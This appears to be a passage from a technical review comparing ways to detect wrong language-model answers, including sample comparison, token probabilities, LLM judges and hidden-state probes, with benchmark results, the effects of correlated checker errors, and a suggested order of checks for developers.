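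| Entrenched | Politician every time | High | A judge that doesn't share the error |
| Confabulation | Surgeon, actor, priest, poet, chemist | Low | Comparing samples; token probabilities; a judge |
| Knotted | Politician every time | Low | Token probabilities; a judge |

The repeated "politician" is realistic, because Chauhan found that models asked about obscure people sometimes settled on the most common answer to that kind of question.

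Drift can happen when an early word settles the answer, even though a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 should rarely give another. If a sample begins "She was elected", the model may write "to parliament" with near certainty, so the average probability over the sentence is high. Whether confidence counts as high or low also depends on the cut-off, which Chauhan put where it best separated right answers from wrong ones for each model and set of questions. For Llama-3-8B on trivia, he measured confidence with P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is true, and counted anything below 0.996 as low.

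The judge is the best test of the scheme, because Chauhan didn't use it to define the four types. Llama-3-8B gave 308 wrong answers to questions from PopQA. By Chauhan's percentages, only the best judge flagged about 65 of them, and only the best sample comparison flagged about 25, so each method caught errors that the other missed. He also predicted that answers about well-known subjects would mostly be consistent and confident, like entrenched errors. They were, but that test included right answers, which one would also expect to be consistent and confident.

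### Detection on three models

Chauhan applied 15 scores to answers from three generators, using about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Six of the scores compare five samples, five use token probabilities, and four come from judges. The table gives the AUROC range for the best score of each kind.

| Questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.79–0.84 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 |
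| PopQA (often obscure facts) | 0.67–0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.69–0.79 |
| HaluEval (questions chosen to test hallucination) | 0.64–0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53–0.57 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.50–0.53 |

No one kind of score was best in every case. Judge scores did best on Llama's trivia answers, token probabilities on GPT-4o's PopQA answers, and sample comparisons on Gemini's PopQA answers.

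Repeated errors may explain the lower trivia figures for the two stronger models, and grading may also explain part of the drop. A program marked an answer right only if it contained the reference answer, so it would reject some correct answers with different wording. GPT-4o had only about 98 answers marked wrong, so a few such mistakes would noticeably change its figure. On PopQA, sample comparison and token probabilities both worked better on GPT-4o than on Llama, so stronger models aren't always harder to check. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these AUROCs are only a rough guide to current models.

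On unanswerable questions, every kind of score performed about as well as guessing. Chauhan attributes this to the model inventing an answer and repeating it confidently, while the judge lacks the same knowledge. P(True) did worse than guessing on GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.33, because it rated invented answers as more likely to be true than admissions of ignorance. He recommends detecting such questions beforehand, then declining them or searching for documents.

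The labels for these questions are rough, though, because the program counted a reply as a fabrication unless it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no clear answer". It would therefore count "philosophers disagree about this" as a fabrication. It labeled 88–93% of the replies as fabrications, which is probably too high. That left only 36 to 60 acceptable replies per model, too few for a precise AUROC.

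### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which include summaries, code, maths and tool use as well as factual questions. All the detectors scored the same answers, and those that compare samples used the same five samples. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers right or wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over the datasets for seven detectors.

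| Detector | What it uses | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a contradiction model | Five samples | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of wording | Five samples | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples and their probabilities | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
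| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | Token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and labelled answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On the 3B model, stated confidence scored 0.58 and the sample comparisons scored 0.68 to 0.69. That gap doesn't seem to hold for larger models. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets, and on five of them stated confidence beat SelfCheckGPT and similarity of wording. On TriviaQA, for example, stated confidence scored 0.80 and the other methods scored 0.72 to 0.75. This fits the earlier evidence that more capable models are better calibrated when they state their confidence.

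Semantic entropy averaged 0.58 to 0.62, well below its 0.79 in the *Nature* study, and the simpler measure of similar wording beat it on all four models. The test was less suited to it, with five samples instead of ten and many long answers. On GSM8K's maths problems it scored only 0.50 to 0.55, perhaps because two solutions can reach the same number by different steps and so not be counted as having the same meaning. On TriviaQA, which is closer to the original study, it scored 0.71 to 0.79, but the measure of similar wording still did better. These results don't support adding a comparison of meanings by default.

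Detectors with access to more information didn't always perform better. On the 3B model, three groups of detectors each averaged about 0.66: those that use only text, those that also use token probabilities, and those that use hidden states. The task mattered more. SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 on tool use, but no detector exceeded 0.70 on news summaries for any of the four models. None of the 16 detectors checks a summary claim by claim against the article, which would be the obvious thing to try.

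The lowest AUROCs probably overstate how well those detectors work. Li and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a high or low score from each detector meant higher risk, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. A detector that ranked right answers as riskier than wrong ones would still appear useful. In Cherif's test of models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three of six detectors, including semantic entropy and a judge, ranked answers backwards. Even for a method that needs no training, a developer needs some labelled answers to check that wrong answers get higher risk scores.

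Li and colleagues also measured running time on the 3B model. Scoring 100 answers took 4.5 seconds with average token probability, 11 with stated confidence and about 440 with the methods that compare samples. These times exclude writing the original answer. If it were included, sampling would take about six times as long as using token probabilities, because the model writes six answers instead of one. In the full results for the four datasets they timed, the five extra answers brought only a small gain, from an average AUROC of 0.67 with token probability to 0.69 and 0.70 with the two sample comparisons in the table.

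### Probes that read hidden states

SAPLMA is a hidden-state probe like the semantic entropy probes described earlier, but it predicts whether an answer is right. A probe had the highest average AUROC on each of the four models, but developers need access to a model's internals to use one.

SAPLMA also had the advantage of labeled training data, which most applications would have to collect. Li and colleagues trained it separately on each dataset, using labels for 60% of the answers. Their timing test used at most 100 answers per dataset, so SAPLMA had only about 60 to learn from. Its average AUROC in that test was 0.58, compared with 0.73 on the same four datasets in the full test. The 0.58 is imprecise because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, but a drop this large suggests that a few dozen labels aren't enough.

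A probe can also fail on new kinds of questions. Chauhan trained one on Llama-3-8B's trivia answers, using the model's last layer. Its AUROC was 0.74 on other trivia questions and 0.43 on unanswerable ones. A probe on a much earlier layer reached 0.63 on the unanswerable questions, which is better than guessing but too weak for a useful filter.

Training models to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones helps. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores, just before the first token was written, for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three question sets, the difference between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, the models still favoured answering 27% of the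 unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components inside each model. Those that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on these components made the right choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did. It also refused answerable questions less than half as often, and its gains carried over to question sets it wasn't trained on. For developers who run an open-weight model, the classifier is a promising way to screen out questions that have no answer, but it doesn't check whether answers to other questions are right.

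### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong answers and flag 15% of right ones, and the application withholds an answer if either flags it. If their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong answers get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% still get through. If their false alarms are independent, the share of right answers blocked rises from 15% to 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%.

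The next table applies this to the generator that gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong.

| Rule for withholding an answer | Wrong answers delivered | Right answers blocked | Wrong among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker flags it | 60 | 105 | 9.2% |
| Either of two flags it, all mistakes independent | 12 | 194 | 2.3% |
| Either of two flags it, both miss the same errors | 60 | 194 | 10.6% |
| Both flag it, all mistakes independent | 108 | 16 | 13.6% |

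Adding a second checker that misses the same errors as the first, but has its own false alarms, removes no more errors and blocks 89 more right answers, so the share of delivered answers that are wrong rises from 9.2% to 10.6%. An independent second checker removes 48 more errors but also blocks 89 more right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

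Real checkers fall between these extremes. Chauhan gives enough detail to calculate the overlap in one case, where Llama-3-8B answered 500 trivia questions and got 205 wrong. Comparing samples missed 63 of those errors, and P(True) missed 58. If the misses were independent, about 18 errors would have got past both methods, but 35 did.

| Check | Wrong answers delivered, of 205 | Right answers blocked, of 295 | Wrong among delivered |
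|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) alone | 58 | 64 | 20% |
| P(True) or sample comparison | 35 | 93 | 15% |

Adding the sample comparison to P(True) removed 23 errors but lost 29 right answers, so it is worth using when the error penalty is above about 1.3. P(True) alone is worth using when the penalty is above about 0.4. A developer should therefore judge each extra check by what it adds to the checks already in place, not by how well it works alone.

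Switching to a different model doesn't make errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of it may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between Qwen and Llama, perhaps because free-text answers can be wrong in far more ways.

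Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. Each judge marked a wrong answer right whenever it would have given the same answer, so the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. An application that uses one company's models both to generate answers and to judge them risks the same problem.

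A more expensive judge may not fix this. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of essay and chatbot grading, each vendor's higher-priced models repeated the decision models' most confident errors. Cascades that passed doubtful verdicts to those models raised accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

### Averaging several scores

An application can combine the scores from several checkers instead of treating each as a separate yes-or-no test. Bouchard and Chauhan use a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for agreement between samples, 0.3 for token probability and 0.2 for a judge. An answer that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on these gets 0.45 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.63. Despite the strong agreement between samples, the judge's score of 0 is enough to make the application withhold the answer if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.6.

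To choose the weights, a developer grades a set of answers, and a program searches for the weights and threshold that work best on that set. *UQLM* (2025) describes the accompanying software and a version of the method that needs no grading. This version combines exact matches between samples, a test for contradictions between them, and the generator's assessment of its own answer.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested tuned weights on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They reported F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the filter accepts. These are the results for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

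| Dataset | Best single score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (commonsense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (often obscure facts) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The weighted average clearly beat the best single score only on GSM8K, and it did worse on PopQA. It still offers some protection against picking the wrong score, since the best single score differed between datasets and the average was never more than 0.04 behind. But a developer with enough graded answers to tune the weights can use the same answers to pick the best single score, which is simpler and may need fewer model calls. The generators, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, were also the main judges, and both are now very old, so a current judge would probably contribute more.

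Chauhan's later results are more favourable to combining methods. He used half of the questions to choose which scores to combine and tested the combinations on the other half. Adding the best sample comparison to the best judge raised AUROC in all nine tests on answerable questions, by 0.01 to 0.07. A weighted average of the top three scores raised AUROC by up to 0.07 over the judge but lowered it slightly in two of the nine tests. On unanswerable questions, the weighted average did worse than the judge for all three models.

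Most of these gains are smaller than the margin of error for a single test, but gains in all nine comparisons are unlikely to be luck. However, the gains are measured only against a judge used alone, and sometimes another score used alone did better than the combination. For Gemini's PopQA answers, comparing samples had an AUROC of 0.79 on the full set of questions, while the best combination reached 0.75 on the test half.

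### An order of checks

None of these comparisons used a 2026 frontier model as the generator. The following order, from cheap to costly, is therefore a starting point for a developer to test on the application's own questions:

1. State the error penalty in the prompt and allow the model to decline. This needs no extra call, and in some of the earlier tests it worked about as well as asking the question twice. Some models ignored the size of the penalty, so it needs testing.
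2. If the application has reliable documents, fetch the relevant ones and check the answer's claims against them. This can catch even an error that the model repeats confidently every time.
3. Score the answer with token probabilities if the provider supplies them, or with stated confidence otherwise, and withhold answers with low scores. Either costs very little. If the developer runs the model and has hundreds of labelled answers, a hidden-state probe may do better.
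4. Have a judge from a different company check the remaining answers. In the tests described earlier, a verdict from GPT-6 Sol cost less than half as much as even the cheapest two-answer check. The texts differed, but a judge will often be cheaper than more samples.
5. Draw extra samples only if labelled answers show that they catch errors the judge misses. Chauhan's results suggest that they often will, but each one costs as much as another answer.
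6. Pass the answers that remain doubtful to a person, or withhold them.

Skipping the later steps when an answer has a high confidence score saves money but is risky, because entrenched errors also have high scores. They would skip the judge, which may be the only check that can catch them. Among Llama's trivia answers, the 35 errors that passed both P(True) and the sample comparison would never have reached the judge. A low score is still a good reason to withhold an answer. Cherif cut the cost of detection by a factor of about 1.7, with little loss of quality, by choosing between cheap and expensive checks for each answer. However, his generators were small models, and a larger share of stronger models' errors may pass a cheap check.

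The evidence is strongest for checking answers against a good source and for combining methods that use different information, such as a judge and a sample comparison. It is weaker for tuning weights and for choosing semantic entropy over simpler measures of agreement. There is little reason to add a second judge unless it has caught errors in the application's own answers that the first judge missed.
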